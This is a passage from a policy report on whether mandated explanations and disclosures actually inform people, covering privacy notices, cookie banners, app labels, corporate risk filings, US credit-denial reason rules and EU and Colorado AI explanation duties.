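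She proposes checking whether patients can use an explanation, rather than whether one was provided. A useful explanation would tell the patient what the system recommends and for which decision, how certain the recommendation is and what that means in practice, what the system's important weaknesses are (such as worse performance for similar patients), and what the alternatives are. Developers would test the explanation on actual patients. Hospitals would make time to discuss it and would judge the discussion by whether the patient could answer questions about these points afterwards.

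This approach applies repeat-back to AI. The consent trials give it reasonable support, though Ankolekar's article is an argument and reports no trial. The approach would also bring back, in a more practical form, some of what the software label contained. A doctor would struggle to tell a patient that a tool performs worse for people like him unless the developer had told the hospital.

However, a test of understanding cannot show whether an explanation is true. Suppose the software marked the spot because of a faint label that one hospital prints on its scans, but the radiologist tells the patient that the spot's edges looked irregular. The patient can repeat this back perfectly, see what it means for him and agree to a biopsy, yet neither he nor the radiologist has any way to find out that the explanation is wrong.

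## Privacy notices, consent banners and app labels

Most websites and apps collect information about their users, such as what they look at, where they are and what device they have. American and European privacy rules have long relied on notice and consent to keep this fair. A firm states what it collects and whom it shares the data with, the user agrees, and the agreement makes the practice lawful. In theory, firms that collect too much will lose customers, because people who dislike the terms will go elsewhere.

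For that to happen, the user has to read and understand the notice and have a real chance to refuse. The firm has to describe its practices truthfully and respect a refusal. Researchers have found failures at each step.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices in the United States, decided in the late 1990s to encourage voluntary privacy policies instead of seeking a general privacy law. *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) describes how the FTC judged the results. A 1998 report found that 92% of American commercial websites collected data but only 14% gave comprehensive notice. The FTC then surveyed hundreds of sites repeatedly, and each year more of them had a policy. The approach was succeeding by that count, which did not measure whether anyone could use the policies. The FTC also had high hopes for privacy seals, which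 private companies awarded to websites after certifying their policies. One study found that sites with the seal of TRUSTe, a leading certifier, typically had less protective policies than sites without it.

### The cost of reading

McDonald and Cranor estimated how long it would take an American to read the privacy policy of every website she visited in a year. The policies of 75 popular sites ranged from 144 to 7,669 words, with a median of 2,514, which takes ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. At an estimated 1,462 sites a year, the reading would take 244 hours (with low and high estimates of 181 and 304), or 40 minutes a day. People spent about 72 minutes a day online at the time.

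The number of sites is the least certain part of the estimate. McDonald and Cranor had no good yearly counts, so they multiplied monthly counts by twelve and removed about 30% for repeat visits. Reading the policies of half as many sites would still take about 122 hours, or three working weeks. Skimming saves little time, since volunteers typically took over six minutes to find one simple fact in a policy, the company's street address. Their best-known figure, a national cost of $781 billion a year, is weaker because nearly four-fifths of it comes from valuing each hour of reading at work at twice the average wage.

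In practice, people skip the reading. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious new social network. They told the students that their university was working with the company and wanted them to evaluate the site before its launch (WTOP, *Social network requires giving up first-born; nobody notices*, 2016). The terms of service allowed NameDrop to share users' data with the National Security Agency and required users to immediately assign their first-born child to the company (quoted in Sovern, *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*). About 98% of the students missed these clauses. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and the average reading time was 73 seconds for a text that needed about half an hour.

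The students had some excuse, since their own university had apparently vouched for the site and no court would have enforced the clause about the child. The experiment is still good evidence that a click on "I agree" shows almost nothing about what a person knows, and a firm can rely on this to hide an unusual term.

### Consent banners in Europe

Since 2009, the European Union's ePrivacy Directive has required websites to get consent before they store or read information on a visitor's device, unless doing so is strictly necessary for the service. The rule mostly concerns cookies, which are small files stored on the device. A site needs no consent for a cookie that remembers a shopping basket, but it does for one that lets advertisers recognize the same person on many sites. In 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) tightened the definition of consent. Consent must be freely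 given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must actively express it, so a box that the website has already ticked does not count. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

Websites responded with consent banners. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) examined 1,000 of them from August 2018, three months after the GDPR took effect. They found that 86% offered visitors either no options or only a confirmation button. The researchers then varied the banner on a German shopping website and recorded what 82,890 visitors did.

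Ticking the boxes in advance had the largest effect. Among visitors who either accepted or declined everything, 0.16% accepted when the boxes for categories such as analytics and marketing were empty, and 84% accepted when they were already ticked. Data from Cookiebot, which supplies banners to other websites, showed the same pattern across some 2,000 sites, with 6% accepting when the boxes were empty and 99% when they were ticked. Both versions gave visitors the same information, so the difference came from the default rather than from what people wanted. A link to the full privacy policy did not significantly change how many people responded to the banner.

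Misunderstanding also played a part. In a small follow-up survey, 28 of 94 people thought that declining cookies would shut them out of the website, and 12 thought the site would ignore their refusal.

In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) measured how many consent banners met the GDPR's minimum requirements. Their program examined 680 popular British websites that used banners from the five largest suppliers. A banner passed if visitors had to do something to consent, if rejecting everything took no more clicks than accepting it, and if no optional boxes were already ticked. Only 11.8% passed. Half had no button to reject everything, and almost a third counted acts such as scrolling or visiting the page as consent.

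Among sites whose consent banners listed the outside companies receiving data, the median number of companies was 315, and their descriptions took an average of 32 minutes to read. In an accompanying experiment, Nouwens and colleagues showed test banners to 40 people in the United States during their ordinary browsing. Removing the "reject all" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Only 17 of 1,280 answers selected particular purposes or companies, although the GDPR requires consent to specific purposes. The participants were mostly young and university-educated, but the much larger German experiment also found that few people make detailed choices.

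### More reject buttons, and what happens after a refusal

Banners have since improved. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used web archives to reconstruct the banners of European sites between 2018 and 2024. Among 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 3% to 31%. The method caught only about half of the banners that a manual check found, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

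Enforcement seems to have caused part of the rise. At the end of 2021, the French privacy regulator, CNIL, penalized Google and Meta for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. Dimova and colleagues count about 16% more compliant French sites by March 2022 and a further 22% by September. They saw no similar jump after CNIL published a recommendation in 2020. Across countries, however, compliance correlated more closely with published guidance than with the number of enforcement cases, and countries with active regulators may care more about privacy anyway. One co-author works for CNIL. The study also found that banner suppliers, which could have changed thousands of sites at once, responded little to the regulators, and that most improvements came from individual website owners.

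A website can offer a reject button and still track visitors who click it. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) cites an automated study of 97,000 European websites in which 65% of those with a reject option set analytics or advertising cookies after the visitor had refused. The study used a program to infer each cookie's purpose, so it probably misjudged some sites. But a regulator who checked only for a reject button would have passed them all. Visitors see the banner disappear and have no reason to suspect that the site ignored their choice.

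In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. One article was meant to reduce the number of consent banners by letting people state their preference once, for instance in their browser, and requiring websites to accept it. The Council, which represents the member governments, removed that article in June 2026. Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, describes intensive lobbying before the removal. Rijo (2026), in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*, reports that a coalition is asking the EU to restore the article.

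On October 21, 2026, the Council settled its negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus. Websites would no longer need consent for cookies that measure audiences or protect the user's device (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). They would also have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). None of this is law yet, and KIberblick expects the European Parliament to decide its position only in February 2027 (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

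These changes would spare people some interruptions, but they would not make websites obey a refusal. The abandoned browser signal might have made refusals easier to enforce. If every site had been required to accept the same signal, a regulator could have sent a refusal to thousands of sites and recorded which ones set advertising cookies anyway. Websites largely ignored an earlier browser signal, Do Not Track, so this one would have needed that kind of enforcement.

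### Short, standard notices

Another remedy is to shorten the notice and make every firm use the same layout. Researchers proposed a privacy label modelled on the nutrition label, and Nouwens and colleagues note that it helped people find information faster and more accurately. But in an experiment, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, found that simpler notices had little or no effect on what people understood or were willing to reveal. The two results may be compatible, since most people aren't looking for an answer and a clear label is useful to those who are.

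American banks provide the largest test of a standard layout. A 1999 law, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, requires financial institutions to tell customers how they share personal information, and the early notices were often long and legalistic. In 2009, eight federal agencies published a two-page model form. Banks don't have to use it, but doing so counts as complying with the law's rules on what a notice must contain, so most have good reason to. The main part of the form is a table that lists reasons for sharing data, such as letting outside companies market to the customer. For each reason, the bank must say whether it shares data and whether the customer can limit the sharing.

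*A Large-Scale Evaluation of U.S. Financial Institutions' Standardized Privacy Notices* (Cranor, Leon and Ur, 2016) compared the notices of 6,191 institutions. Because the notices were standardized, a program could collect and compare them, which would have been impractical for people reading thousands of differently worded policies. The institutions' stated practices varied widely, even among institutions of the same type, so customers who cared about privacy had a real choice. The study also found that some institutions gave customers no way to limit sharing where the law required one, and that others gave contradictory answers.

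Like a nutrition label, the model form has a standard layout, with answers that differ from bank to bank. Most customers probably never compare the answers, but a researcher or regulator can do it for them. However, the study compared the banks' answers only with one another and with the law, not with what the banks did with the data. A bank that answered "no" in every row but secretly sold its customer list would have looked better than banks that admitted sharing data.

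### Labels on apps

Apple began requiring privacy labels in its App Store in December 2020, and Google added a similar section to its store in 2022. The app's developer fills in the label, stating which kinds of data the app collects and why. These statements can be tested, because data has to leave the phone before anyone else can use it.

Within weeks, the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler (2021) checked about two dozen Apple labels against the data the apps sent out. In *I checked Apple's new privacy 'nutrition labels.' Many were false*, he reported that more than a dozen were misleading or wrong. A slime game was labeled "Data Not Collected" but sent information that could identify his phone to Facebook, Google and others. Apple acknowledged in small print that it had not verified the label.

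*Keeping Privacy Labels Honest* (Koch et al., 2022) reports a much larger test. The researchers put known data on test iPhones, opened 1,687 apps from the German store, and searched the outgoing traffic for that data and for connections to known advertising and tracking companies. At least 276 apps (16%) sent data that their labels did not declare. The researchers opened each app without using it, so they would have missed anything sent only after a user logged in or pressed a button. On the other hand, Apple's definition of collection excludes data that a company uses only to answer an immediate request, and traffic alone cannot always show how long a company keeps the data.

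Many of the false labels are probably mistakes. Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels*, watched 12 developers fill in labels for their own apps. Some misread Apple's definitions, and some did not know what data the third-party code in their apps was collecting. A developer in that position can't write an accurate label without first investigating the app, which Apple's form does not require.

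A false label can do more harm than a long policy that nobody reads, because people who read "Data Not Collected" think they have checked the app, while people who skip the policy know they haven't. Labels are quicker to read and make apps easier to compare, but they also make a false answer easier to find and believe. Only testing the app can expose a false label, and Koch and colleagues did this with a set of phones and no help from the developers. Borrowers who are refused a loan can't run an equivalent test, because the reason for the refusal never has to leave the lender's computers.

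## Finance: company risk reports and reasons for refusing credit

American companies with publicly traded shares must publish a report every year. Investors and anyone else can download these reports and compare a company's wording with its competitors' or with its own from the year before, whereas a rejected borrower gets one letter and has nothing to compare it with. Researchers have made these comparisons on a large scale and shown how boilerplate affects disclosures over time. Their findings are useful background to the American law on refusing credit, the oldest explanation requirement for automated scoring.

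### How annual reports filled with standard text

Companies file an annual report, Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. It contains audited accounts and many pages of prose about the business, its lawsuits and its prospects. Since late 2005, most companies have had to include a section on risk factors, the things that could make an investment in the company go wrong.

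Many companies wrote about risk before the SEC required it. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally can't win a lawsuit over a forecast that turned out wrong if the company attached "meaningful cautionary statements" to it. This safe harbour encourages long lists of risks. Courts have refused to count pure boilerplate as meaningful, but a company is still safer listing forty risks than only the three its directors worry about.

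*The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) measured how US companies' annual reports changed between 1996 and 2013. The median length rose from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. Companies used more boilerplate, measured as the number of words in sentences containing phrases that a large share of other companies also used. They also carried over more text from the previous year's report and repeated more sentences word for word within the same report. The reports became harder to read, and specific details such as names, places, dates and amounts made up a smaller share of the text.

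The researchers then used a program that sorts text into topics by which words tend to occur together. Of the 150 topics it found, three accounted for virtually all the growth: risk factors, internal controls (a company's safeguards against error and fraud in its accounts), and fair value (estimates of what assets would sell for today). New requirements from the SEC and the body that sets accounting standards explained most of this growth. Readers had to search through much more text to find the facts, but they did not necessarily learn less, because a report of 50,000 words can contain more facts than one of 23,000 even if the facts are further apart.

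In 2020 the SEC tried to make the risk section more useful. A company whose section runs past 15 pages must now put a summary of no more than two pages near the front of the report. It must also move risks that could apply to any company to the end of the section, under the heading "General Risk Factors". The summary has the same weakness as the one American regulators added to research consent forms, because the full text after it can stay unchanged. The separate heading is a better idea because someone at the company has to decide which warnings are generic. The SEC's staff also write to companies whose filings are vague.

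A standard warning can also mislead. Facebook warned investors in its reports that its users' data might be misused. In 2019 the SEC announced that Facebook would pay $100 million to settle charges that it had presented this risk as hypothetical for more than two years after learning that a developer had misused such data. The developer had passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Investors had little reason to question the warning, because most companies that hold personal data include a similar one.

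### When the wording changes

The repetitive reports still contained some information. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen compared each annual and quarterly report that American companies filed between 1995 and 2014 to the same company's report from a year earlier. They scored each pair for similarity, sorted the companies into five groups from least to most changed, and followed their share prices.

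The companies that had changed their wording most did worse over the following months. An investor who bought shares in the fifth of companies that changed least and bet against the fifth that changed most would have earned roughly 0.3% to 0.6% a month more than standard measures of risk explain. Comparing only the risk-factor sections raised the figure to as much as 1.88% a month. The changes also predicted lower profits and more bankruptcies. Yet share prices hardly moved when the reports came out, which suggests few investors had noticed the new wording.

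One of their examples is Baxter, a maker of medical equipment. In its February 2010 report, Baxter changed how it described its dealings with the FDA over a faulty infusion pump, a device that feeds drugs into a patient's vein. The share price barely reacted to the report, but it fell sharply that spring after the FDA ordered a recall of the pumps.

The copying helps explain why the changes were quite informative, even though a reader could learn little from a single report. A lawyer who starts from last year's text changes it only if something has happened that would make the old wording dangerous to keep, and this is usually bad news. Few people will read 50,000 words to find one altered sentence, but a program can compare two years' reports and find it in seconds.

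The returns may be smaller in practice. They come from historical data and ignore trading costs, and profits of this kind usually shrink once researchers publish them. Companies may also adapt. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that companies whose reports are often downloaded by programs had begun to avoid words that common text-analysis software counts as negative. A company could go further and have an AI system reword the whole report every year, so that comparing one year's report with the next would no longer pick out the sentence that matters.

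Cohen et al.'s method requires a series of texts from the same company. A checker could ask a lender for all of its letters and see whether the reasons change when the applicants do. The method also depends on a penalty for leaving outdated text in place. Baxter's lawyers had to worry that shareholders would sue if the company kept quiet about the pumps, but a lender has less to fear from sending a rejected applicant an outdated reason.

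### The duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibited lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress extended it to race, religion, age and other grounds, and added a duty to tell rejected applicants why. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over from the Federal Reserve in 2011. They apply when a lender takes "adverse action", which includes refusing an application, closing an account, worsening its terms or refusing to raise a credit limit.

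The CFPB's guidance circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) lists the purposes that Congress and the courts gave for this duty. Lenders who know they will have to explain a refusal should be less inclined to discriminate, which is an early version of the telltale heart effect. Applicants who know the reason can improve their credit or correct a mistake in their records. Congress also expected the notices to be good for competition.

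Regulation B requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, including the principal ones. They can't use the common evasions of telling an applicant only that she did not meet their internal standards or that her score was too low. The invented letter about "current lending criteria" at the start of this report would therefore be illegal in the United States, and would have been for decades.

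The lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it can either give the reasons at once or tell her that she has a right to them. In the second case, she has 60 days to ask and the lender has 30 days to answer. The first letter can therefore lawfully omit the reasons, and only applicants who ask will learn why the lender refused them.

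The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It is clearer than most explanation requirements about which part of the process the reasons must come from. If scoring software refuses an application, the reasons must come from the factors in the software. If the application passes the software and an employee then refuses it, they must come from what the employee reviewed. If the score falls between automatic approval and automatic refusal and an employee decides, they must come from both. A lender therefore breaks the rule if its software refuses someone because of her postcode and an employee then picks a plausible debt figure for the letter.

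### The checklist and the nearest box

The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains sample letters for lenders. The best known, Form C-1, has a checklist of 23 reasons, including "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", "Length of employment", "Bankruptcy" and "Limited credit experience", and a twenty-fourth line that reads "Other, specify". The form is a safe harbour, meaning that a lender who uses it properly satisfies the duty to give reasons.

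The appendix has two rules to stop lenders from abusing the checklist. Lenders that commonly refuse people for a reason not on it should add that reason or replace a listed one with it. And if the listed reasons are not the ones the lender used, it can't comply by "simply checking the closest identifiable factor". For example, a lender that counts references from banks but ignores those from finance companies must write "insufficient bank references", because the more general "insufficient credit references" could lead the applicant to collect references that the lender will ignore.

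In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), a car lender had told a man that his credit references were insufficient, when its real concern was his short, thin credit record. A federal appeals court held that the lender's wording did not convey that concern.

The regulation therefore requires the stated reasons to be true, but it requires very little detail. According to both the commentary and the appendix, a lender "need not" describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In their example, a letter may give "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The applicant then has to guess whether the lender thinks she has lived at her address for too long or not long enough. This is easy to guess for residence but much harder for "type of occupation", one of the reasons in the sample letter for lenders that use credit scoring.

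If the lender refused the woman who wanted a delivery van because of her debts, it could tick "Excessive obligations in relation to income", and the letter would be true and lawful. She would know to ask about her debts, but she would have to phone the lender to find out its limit and the repayment figure it had used.

One argument for requiring so little is that a small lender can tick a box properly at almost no cost. Lenders also worry that applicants who know the exact limits will adjust their applications to fit, for instance by moving a debt to a relative for a month. A scoring system may use a factor because it has predicted missed payments, without anyone knowing why. The commentary still requires the lender to name such a factor, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness, and gives "age of automobile" as an example. An applicant who reads that phrase may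 ask questions about the scoring system, so the rule has some value in exposing strange factors.

Applicants can also receive two sets of reasons in one letter. When a lender has used a credit score from an outside agency, another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to list up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries about the applicant. These factors explain the agency's score. Under the commentary, listing them does not satisfy the lender's duty to give its own reasons for the refusal. For example, a lender might refuse someone with an excellent score because her income is too low, and the letter could then list key factors that had nothing to do with the refusal.

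### Which reason comes first

A reason code is a short standard phrase naming a factor that lowered a credit score. An invented example shows how a lender chooses one. The lender awards points for three factors and approves anyone with at least 105. An applicant gets 15 points for card use (the share of her credit card limits she has used), 20 for recent applications for credit and 25 for the length of her credit history. Her total is 60, so the lender refuses her.

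The lender can't find the main reason just by looking for her lowest score, because the factors carry different numbers of points, so it has to compare her with other applicants. The commentary describes two acceptable comparisons, one with the average among all applicants and one with the average among applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. In both, the main reason is the factor on which she falls furthest below the average.

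| Factor | Her points | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall | Average of those who just passed | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 15 | 45 | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Recent applications | 20 | 25 | 5 | 24 | 4 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 50 | 25 | 52 | 27 |
| Total | 60 | 120 | 60 | 106 | 46 |

Her first reason is card use if the lender compares her with all applicants, but length of credit history if it compares her with those who barely passed. Both answers are lawful, even though she and the scoring system are the same in each case. The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either comparison, so it allows a range of answers.

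The choice affects what she does next. She can reduce her card use within weeks by paying off what she owes, but only time will lengthen her credit history. If the letter gives history first, she may reasonably conclude that there is nothing she can do this year.

Here the lender could list all three factors, and only their order would depend on the comparison. Real scoring systems often have more factors than a letter can list. The regulation sets no maximum, but the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and four has become the usual limit. If a system has twelve factors and the letter lists four, the comparison can affect whether a factor appears at all.

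She can't learn from either list what it would take to pass. Suppose the most anyone can score for card use is 55. If she pays off her cards completely, she gains 40 points and reaches 100, which is five points short, so the lender refuses her again. She could get the last five points by not applying for credit for a while, until her score for recent applications rises from 20 to 25. But recent applications have the smallest shortfall in both comparisons, so a lender that gives two reasons would leave them out. The letter would be accurate, but she could follow it exactly and still be refused because it omitted this easy step.

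A reason code shows where a rejected applicant did worse than other people. She probably wants to know what would have changed the decision. The lender could find out by running a counterfactual, a changed version of her application, through the same system, but Regulation B does not require this.

### Models with a thousand inputs

The two methods in the commentary suit a scoring system that adds up points, because each factor has its own score. In many AI models, the effect of one factor depends on the others. A short credit history may count heavily against an applicant with several new cards but not at all against one with a long-standing mortgage. The lender then has no separate score for credit history to compare with an average.

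In its 2020 article *Innovation spotlight*, the CFPB acknowledged that the two methods dated from 1982 and that lenders might not know how to apply them to AI. It also listed the accuracy of explanation software as an open question, particularly for the most complex models. Overall, though, the bureau was encouraging. Lenders need not say how or why a factor counted, and the bureau presented this rule as a "flexibility" that could make AI easier to use. It also offered lenders temporary legal protection to try new kinds of notice.

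Lenders that use such models usually turn to feature attribution methods, such as the well-known LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input contributed to the output. The lender still has to turn the results into reasons, and if a model has a thousand inputs, many of them may have to share one phrase. Suppose a model has ten inputs for card balances in different months, each of which lowered an applicant's score by 3 points, and one input for length of history, which lowered it by 25. History comes first if the lender ranks inputs one by one, but if it groups the ten as "card use", they total 30 points and come first instead. Someone at the lender or its software supplier decides how to group the inputs, and applicants cannot see that decision in the letter.

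By 2022, under new leadership, the CFPB had become less encouraging. It put a note on the 2020 article calling it incomplete. In its May 2022 circular, it told lenders that the duty applies to every credit decision, whatever technology they use. A lender can't defend itself by saying its model is too complicated to understand, and it may not use a model if it can't give specific and accurate reasons for the model's decisions. In a footnote, the CFPB added that explanation software only approximates a model, so lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for some models.

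In a second circular, from September 2023, the CFPB warned lenders that using the checklist in its sample forms would not protect them if the listed reasons did not match the real ones. It also asked for more detail than many lenders were used to giving. If an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would probably not be enough. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped should tell him more than "purchasing history", such as the kind of business or goods involved.

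This reading fits awkwardly with the commentary, which lets a lender write just "length of residence". The best way to reconcile them is to say that a lender must identify the factor precisely but need not explain its effect. The lender would then have to name the kind of shop, but neither circular required it to tell the customer that people who shop there miss more payments.

The CFPB then checked whether lenders were following these rules. Its examiners can inspect a lender's records and models. *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) describes recent CFPB examinations of car lenders whose AI models in some cases used more than a thousand inputs. The examiners found that the lenders had not done enough to ensure that their notices complied, including in how they chose the reasons. The lenders had also never validated that their methods for choosing reasons were accurate.

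The lenders had sent applicants reasons without knowing whether they were true. The examiners did not report that the reasons were false, and they may not have been able to tell. A lender can end up sending unverified reasons without bad intentions. If it buys a model and a program that turns the output into reason codes, its letters will arrive on time and list reasons that sound specific. The findings are a limited measure of the industry because the CFPB did not publish how many lenders it examined or how many letters they had sent. To keep lenders anonymous, it also writes about "institutions" in the plural even when a finding concerns only one.

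The same examinations suggest that some lenders knew little about their models. These lenders had kept any input that seemed to improve accuracy, without working out by how much, and had not documented a business reason for using it. Their employees would have had trouble explaining why an input was in the model, let alone why it had led to a particular refusal.

The examiners ordered the lenders to test and validate their methods. This was more efficient than investigating refusals and correcting letters one by one, because one method produces the reasons for every applicant, and a single test could reveal a fault that affects thousands of letters. The lenders updated their policies and sent in reports on their validation work, which the CFPB was still reviewing when it published the findings. The CFPB did not specify how accurate a method had to be to pass.

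### The guidance goes and the duty stays

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, four months after it published those findings. They were among 67 guidance documents it withdrew that day, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The agency's leadership had changed again after the new president took office in January.

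In its Federal Register notice (2025), the CFPB gave the same three reasons for withdrawing all 67 documents. It now wanted to issue guidance only when doing so was necessary and would reduce the burden on companies. It was reducing its enforcement, so it had no pressing need for guidance. And it did not consider anyone's reliance on the documents a reason to keep them, because guidance is generally not binding. It did not single out the circulars on credit notices as mistaken. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but both circulars were still on its *Withdrawn Guidance* list as of December 2026.

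The withdrawal left the law described above unchanged, so a lender that sends false reasons today breaks the same rules as it would have in 2024. The duty to give specific reasons is in the statute, which only Congress can change. The rule against ticking the nearest box and the requirement that reasons be accurate are in Regulation B and its commentary, which the CFPB left in place. Most of the 2022 circular quoted these texts.

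The most important loss was the circular's statement about validation. The commentary requires accurate reasons but doesn't explain how a lender should check them, and its only advice on choosing them is the two methods from 1982. The circular had filled this gap, and the examiners cited it when they described what the car lenders had failed to do. A lender could still infer that it must validate its reasons, since it can hardly promise accuracy without testing for it, but it no longer has a document from the regulator stating this. NCLC (2025), an article for practitioners by the National Consumer Law Center, explains how borrowers' lawyers can keep using the withdrawn circulars in lawsuits, where a judge may still find the reasoning persuasive.

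The CFPB then changed Regulation B itself, in a final rule that appeared in April 2026 and took effect on July 21. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes three main changes. The rule eliminated the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a policy that disproportionately harmed a protected group even if nobody intended this. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes removes the duty to give reasons. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued on October 29 to overturn the changes.

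The end of the effects test may still weaken checks on the reasons lenders give for refusing credit. In the earlier examinations, CFPB staff studied the models to look for discriminatory effects, and they examined the notices as part of the same fair-lending program. The bureau told Congress in spring 2026 that it had stopped using the effects test and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Examiners can look for such evidence in emails and written policies, so they will have less need to examine a model with a thousand inputs. It is hard to test a reason code without examining the model.

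Other regulators have been more active. State banking regulators published a guide to how their examiners may assess AI, including generative AI (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026). In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending (PYMNTS, *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is also giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. These efforts concentrate on banks, though many car loans come from finance companies that are not banks. State attorneys general and the FTC have some power over those companies, but they mostly act after a complaint and do not routinely send examiners to inspect the models.

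Rejected applicants can also sue under the statute to recover their losses, their legal costs and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. In a class action, the punitive damages can't exceed $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. Spread over 100,000 letters, $500,000 comes to $5 a letter, far below the $40 a true explanation costs the lender in the earlier invented example.

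## What AI laws accept as an explanation and how organisations have complied

Regulation B's duty to explain covers only credit. Newer laws extend it to decisions about hiring, housing, education and public benefits when software contributed to them. These laws differ on what counts as an explanation. Some require a deployer to say how it reached the result, while others come close to accepting a statement that it used software and for what purpose.

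### A phone contract in Vienna

The most demanding standard comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment about a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too low. People can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. The agency had told the customer a score and said that it gave certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. When the Austrian privacy regulator ordered it to tell her more, the agency went to court, arguing that the rest was a trade secret.

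The agency lost in October 2019, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already complied, although it had sent CK no new information. CK sued again, and the second court asked an expert what a sufficient explanation would contain. The expert's list included the data about her that went into the score, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this.

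The court had good reason to want a check, because the score the agency had sent CK showed very good credit standing, yet the operator had refused her for poor credit. She could see the contradiction only because she knew the outcome.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The court said in its press release that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

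This rules out most of the easy ways to comply. A company can't hand over its formula or describe every step of the process, because neither is short and clear enough for the person to use. Nor can it claim that its system is too complex to explain. A general account of how credit scoring works is not enough either, since the person must be able to tell which of her data the company used. The words "actually applied" also exclude a plausible reason chosen after the decision.

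The Court also said that a national court could, for example, accept an explanation that tells the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual, like the one in the specific letter at the start of this report. A lawful explanation can therefore be quite short. This one from an agency would probably comply if it were true: "We scored you on your age, your address and how long you have lived there. You got 48 points and the operator requires 55. With three years at your address instead of one, you would have got 57."

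CK cannot find out on her own whether the explanation is true. The second Austrian court asked whether it must contain enough for her to verify it, but the Court of Justice did not require this. She can check her own data under the general right of access. If the company says that the other information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much she may see. A regulator that holds the formula could use it to test the explanation, but the judgment does not require the regulator to do so.

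The right has other limits. People have to ask for the explanation, and the decision must be fully automated and have legal or similarly serious effects. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court decided that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily, so a credit agency can owe an explanation for an operator's refusal. But an employer may owe no explanation under this article if its recruiters really do weigh a program's output against other evidence. The procedure is also slow. The Court answered more than five years after CK won her first case.

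### Five duties side by side

The GDPR imposes one of the five main duties to explain automated decisions in Europe and the United States. The other four are either very new or not yet fully in force.

| Duty | Who must explain, and when | What the explanation must contain | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Whoever controls the data, on request, after a fully automated decision with serious effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Privacy regulators and courts |
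| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18, from November 20, 2026 | The lender, on request, if its credit assessment involved automated processing | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | Authorities chosen by each country |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer of a high-risk system, on request, after a decision with serious effects | The role of the system and the main elements of the decision | National market regulators |
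| Colorado SB 26-189, from January 1, 2027 | The deployer, without a request, within 30 days of an adverse decision that software materially influenced | In the statute, the decision and the software's role; in draft rules, also the main reasons | The attorney general |
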